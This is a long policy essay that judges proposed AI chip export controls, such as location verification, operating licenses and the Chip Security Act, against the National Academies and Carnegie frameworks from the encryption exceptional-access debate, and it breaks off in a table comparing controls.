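# Judging AI Chip and Model Controls by the Questions of the Encryption Debate

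## Why compare AI chip controls with the fight over encryption?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Since the early 1990s, governments, companies and computer scientists have argued over whether the state should have guaranteed access to encrypted data. A newer argument is about AI chips, the data center processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States restricts the sale of the best of these chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Some members of Congress therefore want to build part of the enforcement into the hardware, so that officials could check which country a chip is in. Under stricter plans, a chip without a valid license would not run.

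Opponents of such plans call them "backdoors" and "kill switches" and cite the encryption debate as proof that governments should leave hardware alone. The comparison is also useful because, after two decades of stalemate over encryption, two groups of experts wrote down the questions any proposal for government access would have to answer. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, did this in 2018, and a working group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, did it in 2019.

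### What encryption protects

Before the internet, encryption served mainly governments and firms with secrets to guard. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) describes how it spread, first to online payments and only in the decade before the report to ordinary messages and the contents of laptops and phones. Encrypting whole disks became attractive to companies partly because US state laws on the loss of personal data gave them a safe harbor if the lost data was encrypted. Encryption now protects phones, company servers and cloud storage from thieves, and individuals from repressive governments. It also protects criminals, often without their choosing it, because manufacturers turn it on by default.

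The police care about who holds the encryption key. Investigators used to take a court order to a telephone or email company and receive readable text. When the key exists only on the user's device, the company has no readable text to give them.

The proposed remedy, exceptional access, is a built-in way for a government to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation, under legal authority such as a warrant. One way to provide it is key escrow, in which someone keeps a copy of the decryption key that an authorized third party can use later. Some disk encryption for businesses already uses this technique to let an IT department recover an employee's files. The dispute is over whether governments should make companies build such a function into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

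Law enforcement officials say that they are "going dark". In a 2014 speech, James Comey, then director of the FBI, said that agents have the legal authority to read communications but "often lack the technical ability to do so." The National Academies committee lists five objections to mandatory access: it would probably be ineffective, and it would weaken cybersecurity, threaten privacy and civil liberties, put US companies at a disadvantage, and slow innovation in encryption. Some former intelligence chiefs also doubt that agencies are going dark. Mike McConnell, who once ran the National Security Agency (NSA), said that the agency collected signals intelligence better than ever even though it had lost the argument over access in the 1990s. The committee noted that both camps can be right about the facts, because the amounts of useful data and unreadable data have grown together.

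### The Clipper Chip and the San Bernardino iPhone

McConnell's agency lost the argument over key escrow. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the NSA had designed. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies would each keep half of a copy of that key. With every call, the chip sent a short data field containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Agents with legal authority could collect the two halves, decrypt the field and listen to the call.

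In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the key escrow. The receiving chip accepted any data field with a valid 16-bit checksum, and a random field would pass about once in 65,536 tries. A user with a computer could generate random fields until one passed. The call would then have the full strength of the NSA's encryption, and anyone listening could not use the escrowed keys to decrypt it.

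The government eventually abandoned its push for key deposits. The National Academies committee attributes the retreat to a long debate about the value of spreading encryption, the technical difficulty of recovering keys, and doubts that Congress and the public would accept the scheme. The government had also long restricted exports of products with strong encryption to keep them from foreign adversaries, which was a nuisance to US vendors who wanted to sell one version worldwide. It gave up much of this policy in the late 1990s, because online commerce needed encryption and officials worried about the competitiveness of US industry. Chip companies make a very similar argument about their own foreign customers today.

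The best-known later clash came in 2016, when the FBI could not read an iPhone from its investigation of a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019) recounts that the FBI asked Apple to write software that would circumvent the phone's encryption, and Apple replied that such software would endanger its other customers. The FBI then found a way into the phone without Apple, and the courts never settled the issue.

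In the Clipper dispute, the government wanted access built into every device in advance. In the San Bernardino dispute, it wanted a company's help with one device after a crime, and Apple argued that the help could not be confined to that device. Neither dispute produced a rule that anyone could apply to the next proposal, and the two expert groups tried to fill roughly that gap.

### AI chips and the limits on their export

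Training modern AI models takes enormous amounts of computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade, and that a leading developer typically uses a very large number of advanced chips, for example more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 model. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the design of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture.

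That concentration makes the chips attractive to regulators. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, but a chip is a physical object that only a few companies can make. High-end AI chips were also less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to a figure O'Gara and colleagues cite, so a rule about them need not affect phones or laptops. On this point the comparison with encryption favors the chip regulators, because a phone mandate affects the general public, while a rule about AI chips mostly affects the owners of data centers.

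The US government has barred exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China since September 2022 (Fortune, 2025). Officials and legislators fear that the chips would strengthen China's military and its ability to mount cyberattacks. A group of Democratic senators cited both concerns, according to Newsday, when the Commerce Department allowed sales of the H200, an older model, to approved Chinese customers. The newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred. The rules on which chips can be sold have changed with the politics and may well change again.

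Enforcement is the weak point because Chinese buyers can get chips through other countries. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, describes the usual route. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them on to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that valued the Nvidia chips smuggled in three months at $1 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. By October 2026 the company had softened its position, calling the diverted chips "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already had, as reported in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo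 en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function of a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs it) or its server that helps to verify or enforce a rule about the chip's use. The simplest example is location verification, which checks that a chip is still in the country where its owner said it would be. An operating license goes much further, because the chip must hold a signed, expiring permission to keep working at full performance. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable checks could spare some countries from export controls. If Washington could tell where chips in a third country had gone, it would have less reason to block exports to that country.

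### Where the word "backdoor" came in

The charge that chip mandates are kill switches had some basis at the start, because an early proposal included an off-switch in the ordinary sense of the term. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping them from booting if they lacked a proper export license.

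The bill that Foster then co-sponsored, the Chip Security Act of May 2025, kept only the tracking. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the draft contained no mandatory kill switch and prohibited any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. Infobae notes that officials could therefore locate a chip in the wrong country but not turn it off.

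Nvidia answered in August 2025, in a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. The company was addressing both Congress, which was considering the bill, and a Chinese regulator, which had just summoned it over alleged security risks in its chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since an attacker who found it could use it as well as the government could. He compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He accepts features such as remote wipe on a phone, because the owner chooses and controls them. He cites the Clipper Chip as historical proof, saying that this government backdoor had flaws that let malicious parties tamper with the system, created a central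 weakness for adversaries to exploit, and damaged public confidence.

The analogy is fairly good on trust, since doubts about public acceptance helped defeat key escrow. It is weaker on security than Reber suggests. Blaze's attack let users escape government surveillance but did not let strangers listen to anyone's calls, so it is more a lesson about whether a control works than about whether it endangers its owner. Nvidia also treats three different powers as one. Clipper would have let the government read communications, and a kill switch would let someone stop a machine. A location check does neither, and Nvidia's post has no separate argument against it.

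Advocates of the bill make this point. Transformer explains that in the most discussed method, a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and times the reply, which proves that the chip is no farther away than a signal could travel in that time. This gives a rough distance without exposing the data on the chip. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research organization, adds that chips already transmit a great deal of information about their temperature and power use, so a location check would add little to what they send.

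This seems right as an answer to the charge of data access, but it does not settle every concern. A chip that reports its location still serves someone other than its owner, and O'Gara and colleagues, who favor research on such mechanisms, warn that careless designs could become tools of surveillance or leak trade secrets. Foster, one of the tracking bill's sponsors, also intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require operators of advanced chips to hold licenses, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Someone who fears that tracking is a first step toward an off-switch can point to his plan.

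Nvidia has since moved some way toward the advocates. In March 2026 its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, still called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could of course meet them, though Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and the company did not confirm his account. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips for government audits. At the time, US authorities were investigating one of its customers for alleged smuggling. Nvidia can say that customers know about the software, as Reber's post had recommended, but these providers can no longer decline it.

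The two debates also share people. Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence agencies' advanced research office, was a member of the Carnegie group while he led Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which he had founded. Infobae reports that in September 2026 the center found signal-based location checks to be the cheapest option under the Chip Security Act. Matheny became president of RAND, a policy research organization, in 2022, and RAND published a paper on hardware-enabled governance in 2024. Its lead author, Gabriel Kulp, also co-wrote the report by O'Gara and colleagues, in his own name rather than RAND's. These connections are thin evidence that one debate shaped the other, but the people behind the chip proposals had heard of Clipper.

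### What a framework of questions can and cannot do

The National Academies committee wanted its questions to help policymakers decide whether an approach is desirable and carry out whatever they choose with the least harm. Both aims depend on asking the same question about several designs.

Chip controls that can accomplish more also tend to carry more risk. General arguments about "backdoors" often hide this trade-off, and the questions from the encryption debate bring it out. An inspector who visits a data center and counts the chips adds no code to them, so the visit gives hackers no new way in. But Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, and an owner who expects the inspector can move the evidence first. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection doesn't depend on it. A location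 signal from the chip is harder to cheat, but it requires new software and a network of servers that estimate roughly where the chips are. An operating license could stop a smuggled chip from working, which neither of the other measures can do, but it would depend on a signing key that an enemy might steal or a government might abuse.

The list does not settle how much risk is worth accepting. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace group reached this limit. Its members agreed that developers can build systems with access for third parties, but the group reports "significant disagreement" about whether the law should require them to, and it endorsed no mandate. People who think Chinese access to advanced AI chips is a grave military danger will accept weaknesses in a chip that others would not, even if both fill in the list honestly.

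Some of the premises also lie outside any such framework. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at Carnegie, told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and he doubted that it would care for much longer. Congress has since moved the other way. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in early December 2026 the leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. If the bill passes, the Commerce Department will choose which mechanism exporters must use, and it will have to compare audits, signals and declarations whether or not it uses anyone's list.

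## What do the National Academies and Carnegie frameworks ask?

The 2018 report's committee had the task of describing the options and trade-offs for government access to encrypted data, and of looking for ways to characterize the risks so that others could weigh them against the benefits to investigators. Its task did not include deciding whether the government should get access. The Hewlett Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the National Science Foundation funded the work. According to FCW's *Inconclusive encryption report straddles ongoing policy debate* (2018), the funders required the committee to avoid specific recommendations.

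Fred Cate of Indiana University chaired the fourteen-member committee. Its members included the cryptographers Dan Boneh and Shafrira Goldwasser, employees of Microsoft, Intel and Google, an officer of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, and Kate Martin of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Such a group was unlikely to agree on a mandate, but it could agree on the questions any proposal has to answer.

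### The eight Academies questions

The National Academies committee directs its questions at any "approach", a word it uses broadly. An approach can be a law that makes phone manufacturers guarantee access, or a particular technology, but it can also be a decision to give the police more money for methods they already have. The same list can therefore compare a mandate with a bigger police budget. Shortened, the questions are:

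1. How far would the approach give investigators readable data at the scale, speed and reliability its supporters want?
2. How would it affect the security of the device or data concerned, and cybersecurity in general?
3. How would it affect the privacy, civil liberties and human rights of the people targeted, and of others?
4. How would it affect commerce, economic competitiveness and innovation?
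5. What would it cost, and who would pay?
6. How well does it fit existing law and the government's other priorities?
7. How would the international context affect it, and what would it do internationally?
8. How far could anyone evaluate and oversee it effectively while it is in use?

Question 1 has four elements: whether the approach works at all, what scale, speed and reliability the objective requires, whether the approach reaches that level, and how long it will keep working as technology changes. The second element is important but easy to skip. The FBI reportedly paid around $1 million for a way into the San Bernardino phone. That may be a sensible price for one phone in a terrorism case, but the method would be useless for thousands of ordinary investigations. The committee also wants the whole process tested, because a way around a phone's encryption is of little use without a reliable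 way to check that the person asking is a real official with legal authority. Users may also defeat the approach, for example by installing an encrypted app. The committee expects an approach to be worth the effort and the trade-offs, even if it doesn't deliver everything.

Under Question 2, the committee distinguishes the effect on the targeted device's security from the effect on everyone else's, and considers the wider effect harder to judge and more important. Tricking a suspect into revealing a password endangers one phone, whereas a legal limit on the strength of encryption weakens every product. The committee also asks whether outsiders could exploit the method, whether anyone could detect the theft of credentials and cancel them, and how much abuse could follow. It had reason to worry, because hacking tools reportedly stolen from the CIA and the NSA had appeared in public in 2016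 and 2017.

Question 3 covers both the targets of surveillance and everyone else. For targets, the committee asks whether officials can get access only with proper authorization, and only to the content it covers. For everyone else, it asks about accidental or deliberate surveillance, the messages of people who happen to talk to a target, and whether even lawful surveillance could grow enough to chill free speech. The pre-publication copy had "targeted individuals and groups". The final text has "and others", which fits better because half of the question concerns people who are not targets.

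Questions 4 and 5 both concern money. Question 4 covers markets, including whether US companies could still sell their products abroad as secure and whether researchers could keep improving encryption. Question 5 covers the costs of engineering, testing, compliance and oversight, as well as losses from customers who go elsewhere and products that companies never launch. It also matters who pays. For example, the government covered only part of the industry's costs under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone carriers to make their networks ready for wiretaps.

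Question 6 begins with legality, but a lawful approach can still conflict with another policy. For example, the United States has, at least historically, supported democracy movements abroad, and protesters use encrypted messages to organize. The committee adds that unsettled law can be a reason for caution, such as the question of whether the Constitution allows the police to make a suspect hand over a passcode.

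Question 7 covers the effects of a US mandate on trade, privacy agreements with Europe and foreign users who aren't suspected of anything. It also covers how foreign conduct could defeat the mandate, because users can switch to products from countries without one. The National Academies committee cites an estimate that 545 of the 846 encryption products on the market in early 2016 came from outside the United States.

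Question 8 is based on the premise that any means of government access can be misused, and that misuse of more powerful means does more harm. The committee wants an audit mechanism that would detect misuse, authorized use that has unintended effects on particular populations, and any decline in how well the approach works. Discussions of oversight rarely include the last of these, but without such a check the government would go on spending money on a control that had stopped working.

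### The three proposals behind the questions

The National Academies committee developed and tested its list of questions using ideas for exceptional access that three people with backgrounds in security and systems had presented.

Ernie Brickell, formerly chief security architect at Intel, described protected partitions, a security feature of future processors. Manufacturers could use them to let the police into a phone in their physical possession or to allow remote access. They could also run key escrow for most apps while exempting a set of approved apps.

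Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed storing each phone's unlock key in the phone's own hardware, where the police could reach it only through an internal connection. A "proof-of-effort" lock would then delay their access. Needing physical possession and time for each phone would keep an agency from secretly searching millions of them.

Ray Ozzie, a former chief technical officer of Microsoft, argued that because people already trust a phone's maker to send software updates, which could do anything to the phone, they should be able to trust the same company with keys for exceptional access. The comparison is attractive but leaves out how often the keys would be used. A company uses its update-signing keys a few times a year, on a schedule, and can take precautions each time, but it might use unlock keys many times a day, and precautions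 tend to slip when use is routine.

The committee reached no conclusions about the merits of the three proposals because none of the presenters had supplied enough detail for a technical evaluation, and the committee was not in a position to do such intensive work. It also noted that, at an earlier workshop, Butler Lampson of Microsoft had suggested splitting an escrowed key among several agents.

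Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018) soon applied the Academies' questions to CLEAR, Ozzie's proposal, in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework*. The five experts included Matt Blaze, who had found the way around the Clipper Chip's escrow, and two members of the Academies committee, Boneh and Susan Landau.

Under CLEAR, the phone encrypts its disk key with the manufacturer's public key. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the manufacturer's private key can decrypt that data. The phone stores the encrypted, or "wrapped," disk key outside its encrypted storage. Once police have seized the phone and obtained a court order, they make it display the wrapped key and send that key to the manufacturer. The manufacturer decrypts it and returns the disk key. The phone then unlocks and permanently stops accepting changes to its memory, which preserves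 the evidence and ruins the phone.

On Question 1, Bellovin and colleagues found that the owner could defeat the scheme by downloading an app that adds another layer of encryption. On Question 2, they noted that a thief who obtained the manufacturer's private key would endanger every phone the company had made. They also cited an attack that Tromer (2018) describes in *Eran Tromer's Attack on Ray Ozzie's CLEAR Protocol*. A criminal who has a victim's locked phone sets up a second phone to display the victim's wrapped key, and gets the police to try to open this decoy. The manufacturer's reply, meant for the decoy, is the key to the victim's phone. The attack works because the police have to trust a device that a criminal gave them.

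On the economic questions, they argued that every new phone company would need a staffed office to answer police requests, which would burden small firms and open-source developers. Exempting small firms would give them a reason to stay small. The police would also have to buy a replacement phone for each unlocking, probably for several hundred dollars. The nearest precedent for the manufacturers' costs was CALEA. Congress had appropriated $500 million for it, which did not cover converting every telephone switch. On Question 7, they expected nearly every other developed country to demand the same access, and many to insist on unlocking centers in their own territory. They gave no separate answer to Question 8.

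Bellovin and colleagues concluded that most of their answers amounted to "It is impossible to determine" and that CLEAR was a sketch rather than a proposal. This slightly understates what they found. Although the missing detail kept them from judging the effect on civil liberties and the likelihood of improper requests, they still identified a workaround, a single point of failure and a working attack, and predicted what foreign governments would demand. The short list of definite questions was evidently of some use even on a sketch, and it exposed weaknesses that a general argument about trusting manufacturers had not.

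### What the Academies committee could not measure

The National Academies committee acknowledged that some of its questions had no good answers yet. The FBI and some local agencies had counted phones they could not unlock, but the counts were incomplete and did not show how often an investigation failed as a result. Nobody had a system for collecting such figures, least of all from local police. There was also little data on how many criminals deliberately use encryption rather than benefit from a phone's default settings.

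Security risk was also hard to measure. Critics say that exceptional access adds risk to systems already in danger, but experts cannot measure a computer system's security well even before exceptional access is added. The committee could say only that a failure might be improbable but affect many or all of a product's users.

It was also uncertain how people and companies would respond. If US products had to provide access, some criminals would install foreign encryption software, and the committee put the share at more than 0 percent and less than 100 percent. It gave the same range for the share of foreign companies that might stop buying American products. Manufacturers could also encrypt the cloud backups that investigators use when they cannot open a phone. A rule for consumer products alone would still affect company systems, because employees use their own phones to log in to them.

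The committee members did agree that exceptional access necessarily weakens security to some degree, and that its absence necessarily hampers investigations to some degree. This modest statement, signed by both cryptographers and a police officer, rules out either side's claim that its preferred policy has no drawbacks. The dispute is about how large the two effects are, and the committee had no figures for either.

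### How the Carnegie group narrowed the problem

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Princeton University convened a working group that aimed to build on the 2018 report. Its 21 members included the FBI's former top lawyer Jim Baker, former deputy directors of the FBI, CIA and NSA, civil rights advocates, and computer scientists. Landau served on both bodies, and four other members of the Carnegie group had reviewed the Academies' draft.

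Where the Academies committee had left its list open to every kind of access, the Carnegie group tried to find one case small enough for productive discussion. It drew a decision tree with six branches and at each one set aside what looked harder:

- It chose domestic police work over foreign intelligence, because spies have options that the police do not.
- It chose data at rest, stored on a device, over data in motion, such as messages on their way between phones.
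- It chose mobile phones over laptops and cloud storage. Owners of laptops can change the software too freely for an access scheme to hold, and cloud companies often keep keys that they can use to answer a court order.
- It chose key escrow over special software updates that would open a suspect's phone.
- It chose a key that stays on the phone over a central store of keys, which would attract attackers and could expose many or all users at once.
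- It chose access that requires physical control of the phone over remote access, which an attacker could automate.

The remaining case is a seized phone that contains its own key. The group's example is a money-laundering suspect who keeps evidence only on her phone and refuses to give the password. If agents guess too often, the phone will erase itself. With a warrant, they would extract the key, which unlocks only that phone.

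By focusing on data at rest, the group left out encrypted messaging, which the police often name as a major obstacle. Its reason was technical. Modern messaging systems use a separate session key for each message, unrelated to the long-term keys that start the conversation, so an attacker who breaks one message learns nothing about the others. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. To give the police access later, someone would have to record, escrow or link the session keys, which would remove that protection and create a huge target for criminals and foreign spies. The group found no approach that seemed reasonably promising, and advised against any policy change that would allow access to data in motion, at least for now. This was a considerable concession from a group that included former senior officials of the FBI and the NSA.

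The group was less sure about software updates. A special update for one phone might be a narrow tool, and supporters pointed out that nobody had good evidence that users would react by refusing updates. Opponents feared that users would distrust updates and skip them, leaving security flaws that hackers could exploit. Members of minority groups who fear the police might refuse most often. The group set updates aside because it could not agree, which is a weaker reason than the one it gave for data in motion.

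### The eight Carnegie principles

For the remaining case, the group wrote eight unranked principles and agreed that any proposal should, at a minimum, meet all of them.

- Law enforcement utility: the proposal meaningfully and predictably addresses a legitimate problem that the police have shown to exist.
- Equity: it has real safeguards against worsening existing disparities in policing, such as those of race, class or religion.
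- Specificity: the means of opening one phone opens only that phone, and nobody could practically turn it to mass surveillance, even if part of it were compromised.
- Focus: it does not appreciably reduce cybersecurity for the public, only for people whom the police may lawfully search.
- Authorization: officials can use it only after proper legal process, such as a warrant.
- Limitation: the legal standard confines it appropriately, for example to serious crimes and particular searches.
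- Auditability: each use leaves a record that overseers can check, and the phone's owner eventually learns of it.
- Transparency, evaluation and oversight: the government documents and publicly reports its use well enough for policymakers and the public to hold it to account.

The Carnegie group started from a 2018 paper by Savage, whose design the Academies committee had used to test its questions. The group took authorization from the paper and reworked two other ideas. Savage's requirement that access must not scale up to mass surveillance became part of specificity. His transparency requirement became auditability, which allows for delay because the police sometimes need to keep an investigation secret. The group added others, including utility and equity, to fill gaps.

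Other designers have criticized Savage's approach too. In *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019) objected that both he and Ozzie still rely on private companies to hold the government back. The properties they proposed for a lawful access scheme overlap with Savage's but add a "social cost". In their design, each phone secretly picks other people's phones at random as its delegates. The police need approval from independent custodians, such as courts and civil rights groups, to learn who the delegates are, and must then physically find enough of them to unlock the phone. Even an agency with an unlimited budget would have to trouble strangers each time, and the public would notice. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler do not advocate a mandate and admit that their scheme depends on trustworthy independent institutions. None of the Carnegie principles requires a scheme to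 impose a social cost deliberately.

### The nine Carnegie scenarios

The group also wanted each proposal tested against concrete situations. It called them use cases and wrote nine:

| Scenario | What happens | What the group wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International border | A foreign border or intelligence service takes a traveler's phone and tries to open it without the traveler's help. | Could it subvert the protections on one phone, or on many? |
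| 2. Remote access | Skilled, well-funded hackers look for a way into phones in bulk. | Does the scheme give them an access point, and how likely are they to succeed? |
| 3. Individual misuse | Someone holding another person's phone, for example in a marriage dispute, tries to read it. | What stops them, and would success expose other phones? |
| 4. Disabling by a suspect | A suspect facing arrest tries to keep the police out of her phone. | How hard is this, and would the suspects who matter most manage it? |
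| 5. Supply chain | A hostile government plants compromised hardware or software in phones. | Which components would it need, and how far would the damage spread? |
| 6. Insider threat | Someone inside the manufacturer, the service provider or the police subverts the system. | Could this person open one phone, or a massive number? |
| 7. Local policing | Local forces get the capability as well as the FBI. | Can they audit it, and would it worsen racial inequities? |
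| 8. Technology competition | US law makes companies build the system into their phones. | Would they lose sales or face conflicting laws abroad? |
| 9. Human and civil rights | A repressive regime wants data without legitimate legal process. | What protects the targets, and what could happen to them? |

In every scenario, the group asks whether an attacker can compromise an individual phone and how many phones an attacker can compromise. The number matters because a flaw that lets a jealous husband read his wife's phone does serious but limited harm, while the same flaw could expose a whole country if a remote attacker could use it. Because phones already have flaws, the group always compares a scheme with the status quo, under reasonable assumptions about engineering and user behavior, to judge the risk it adds.

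The two general questions fit some scenarios better than others. Scenario 8 is about markets, and scenario 7 is largely about how the police behave when the system works as designed. The group wrote longer lists of questions specific to these two, and a reader who applied only the general ones would miss most of what the scenarios cover.

### Open questions and minimum requirements

The National Academies' questions all begin "To what extent", so the answers are matters of degree and none disqualifies a proposal. The committee warns that potential flaws do not necessarily invalidate an option. A proposal can, however, fail a Carnegie principle.

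In the case of CLEAR, Bellovin and colleagues could answer Question 2 by recording that the manufacturer's private key was a danger to every phone the company sold, and leave policymakers to decide whether the danger was worth it. The same key looks close to disqualifying under the specificity principle, because the Carnegie group's example of specificity is the absence of a master secret key. A defender could reply that the key is useless without the phone in hand, so mass surveillance is still impractical. But the defender would have to make that case, and an open question like Question 2 puts less pressure on them to do so.

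The Carnegie group's minimum requirements are less strict than they appear, however. A proposal must help the police "meaningfully" without "appreciably" weakening public security, but the group defines neither word. Two people who disagree about exceptional access could apply the focus principle to the same design and reach opposite conclusions. The group also had no better measurements than the Academies committee, and it is hard to apply a minimum standard to something nobody can measure.

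The two lists also cover different ground. None of the Carnegie principles deals with cost, and competitiveness and foreign governments come up only in Carnegie's scenarios. The Academies questions do not mention racial or class disparities in policing, except perhaps in Question 8's example of unintended effects on specific populations. The Academies list is better for comparing unlike things, such as a mandate and a larger budget, while the Carnegie method suits a single design at the engineering stage. The Carnegie group wrote that others can and should adapt its principles to other parts of the encryption debate, but did not say how.

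### How people received the reports

Press coverage in 2018 focused on the Academies report's lack of an answer. FCW called the report "inconclusive" in its headline, and Nextgov titled its article *No Easy Answers, Just More Questions in Major Encryption Report*. Cate told FCW that the ban on recommendations frustrated the committee at first but turned out to help. He said the sides in the debate "rarely can agree on the same facts or even the same vocabulary", so a common account that such a diverse committee could sign was a necessary step.

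EFF, a digital rights group that had briefed the committee, called the report's framing "hopelessly slanted", saying that for every option it examined, including no legislation, the committee treated the government's wish for readable data as the goal and everything else as a trade-off. EFF also complained that civil liberties got only three pages out of nearly a hundred. It thought the main question was whether to compromise encryption, and that the committee had treated this as part of the question of how to do so.

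EFF has a point about the order of the list. It starts with Question 1, which measures success by the access that proponents seek, rather than with whether they should seek it. Still, a legislator would have good reason to reject an approach that scored badly on Questions 2 and 3, and the committee deliberately made the list usable for alternatives to a mandate. The omission that EFF criticized was also a condition of the study, so the committee could not have fixed it with more careful drafting.

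The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, drew a stronger conclusion from the questions than the committee had. In New America's *National Academies Report on Encryption Should Pave the Way* (2018), its policy counsel, Robyn Greene, said that after three years of debating such questions, "the only appropriate answer" was to adopt no policy that would weaken or limit access to encryption. To reach that conclusion from the questions, Greene also needs the premise that any loss of security for the public outweighs whatever the police gain. Many cryptographers would accept this premise, and the CLEAR analysis gives it some support, but it is a judgment about values and unmeasured risks. Her colleague Sharon Bradford Franklin asked only that the administration and Congress be sure they could answer the questions before limiting strong encryption, which is closer to what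 the committee had in mind.

Skeptics received the Carnegie paper more warmly but remained unconvinced. Techdirt's *Encryption Working Group Releases Paper To 'Move The Conversation Forward'* praised the principles and scenarios as the right way to stress-test a proposal, but doubted that any proposal would survive. It also expected officials to ignore the method and keep demanding that engineers try harder. Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *More on Law Enforcement Backdoor Demands*, on his blog, that he did not believe in access to data at rest either. He still called separating data at rest from data in motion a big step forward, given that Baker and a former NSA deputy director had signed the paper. He overstated the group's conclusions by listing "no key escrow" among them. The group rejected central stores of keys but chose escrow on the phone itself as the version worth discussing.

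Another objection was that the scenarios were too American and left out authoritarian states and the activists they pursue. This is wrong about the list itself, which includes a repressive regime in scenario 9 and a foreign border service in scenario 1. But the group wrote for policymakers in Washington, and some of its principles assume a working legal system. Court authorization protects very little where judges do what the government tells them. The group recognized part of this danger when it warned that American policy would make it seem more legitimate for countries with weaker judicial protections to do the same. None of the scenarios covers a government that starts out well and then changes, even though a country with trustworthy courts today cannot promise phone owners the same in twenty years.

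### The frameworks in later disputes

In 2021, Apple planned to check users' photos for images of child sexual abuse through client-side scanning, a technology the Carnegie group had not considered when it drafted its principles. In client-side scanning, software on the user's own device checks content against a list of targets, so it can find illegal material even if the user later sends it encrypted. Landau and Ronald Rivest, both members of the Carnegie group, co-wrote *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), which applies all eight principles to such systems.

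The principles needed some adapting because they describe the police opening one phone, while a scanner may run on every phone. Auditability, for example, meant that users could eventually learn what the software had scanned and reported, and that qualified outsiders could examine the target images. Because possessing those images is illegal, lawmakers would have to create legal protection for the auditors. For law enforcement utility, the scanner would need low rates of missed material and false alarms, and would have to handle video, which had made up most abuse material for some years.

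Landau, Rivest and their co-authors concluded that a scanner on all devices fails the principles of authorization, specificity and focus. It runs without a warrant, governments could easily repurpose it for mass surveillance, and even a dormant version creates a weakness in every phone. They thought a scanner that police install on one person's device after a court order would fit the principles much better. They credited Apple under the transparency principle for publishing its design and for delaying the launch after researchers published attacks on its matching algorithm.

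These failures follow almost directly from the principles' origin. The Carnegie group had narrowed its subject to a single phone in police custody, so a system that checks everybody cannot satisfy its rules, which were written for targeted searches. A supporter of scanning could object that this judges one kind of control by the standards of another. The objection has some force, but a future government could still change the list of targets, which is the danger the specificity principle is meant to guard against.

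*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) takes the other side of that dispute. It concedes that the social risks of client-side scanning have no simple technical solution and deserve democratic debate, but argues that they are not unprecedented and that the privacy risk is likely manageable in most cases. It also notes that a report to the police is only one possible outcome when software detects a suspected image. Its approach is to analyze particular scanning technologies on particular services and weigh their benefits to users. *Bugs in our Pockets*, by contrast, treats a scanner installed on every device as a failure, however accurate it is.

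## Which AI chip and model controls are being proposed, and how do they work?

The Carnegie group settled which device, data and key were at issue before judging any proposal. People who argue about AI controls often skip this step, so "chip security" can mean anything from an inspector counting servers to a processor that stops working when its permission expires.

The proposals fall into four groups. Two of them, location verification and operating licenses, were mentioned earlier. The third, workload verification, means checking facts about the computation a chip performs, such as its size or type, ideally without revealing its content. The fourth applies to AI models, mostly to their weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy.

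Applying the encryption debate's questions to these controls requires knowing who holds the keys, what data leaves the chip, and what a government could do. The table gives brief answers and shows how ready each control is.

| Control | Who holds the keys | What leaves the chip | What a government could do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed performance limit | Nobody | Nothing | Set the limit before the sale | Deployed |
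| Signal-based location check | The chip has a signing key, and its maker vouches for it | The chip's identity and the time of its reply | Learn roughly where the chip is | Demonstrated |
| Operating license | The license issuer | Random numbers, with each request for renewal | Stop a chip by not renewing | On paper |
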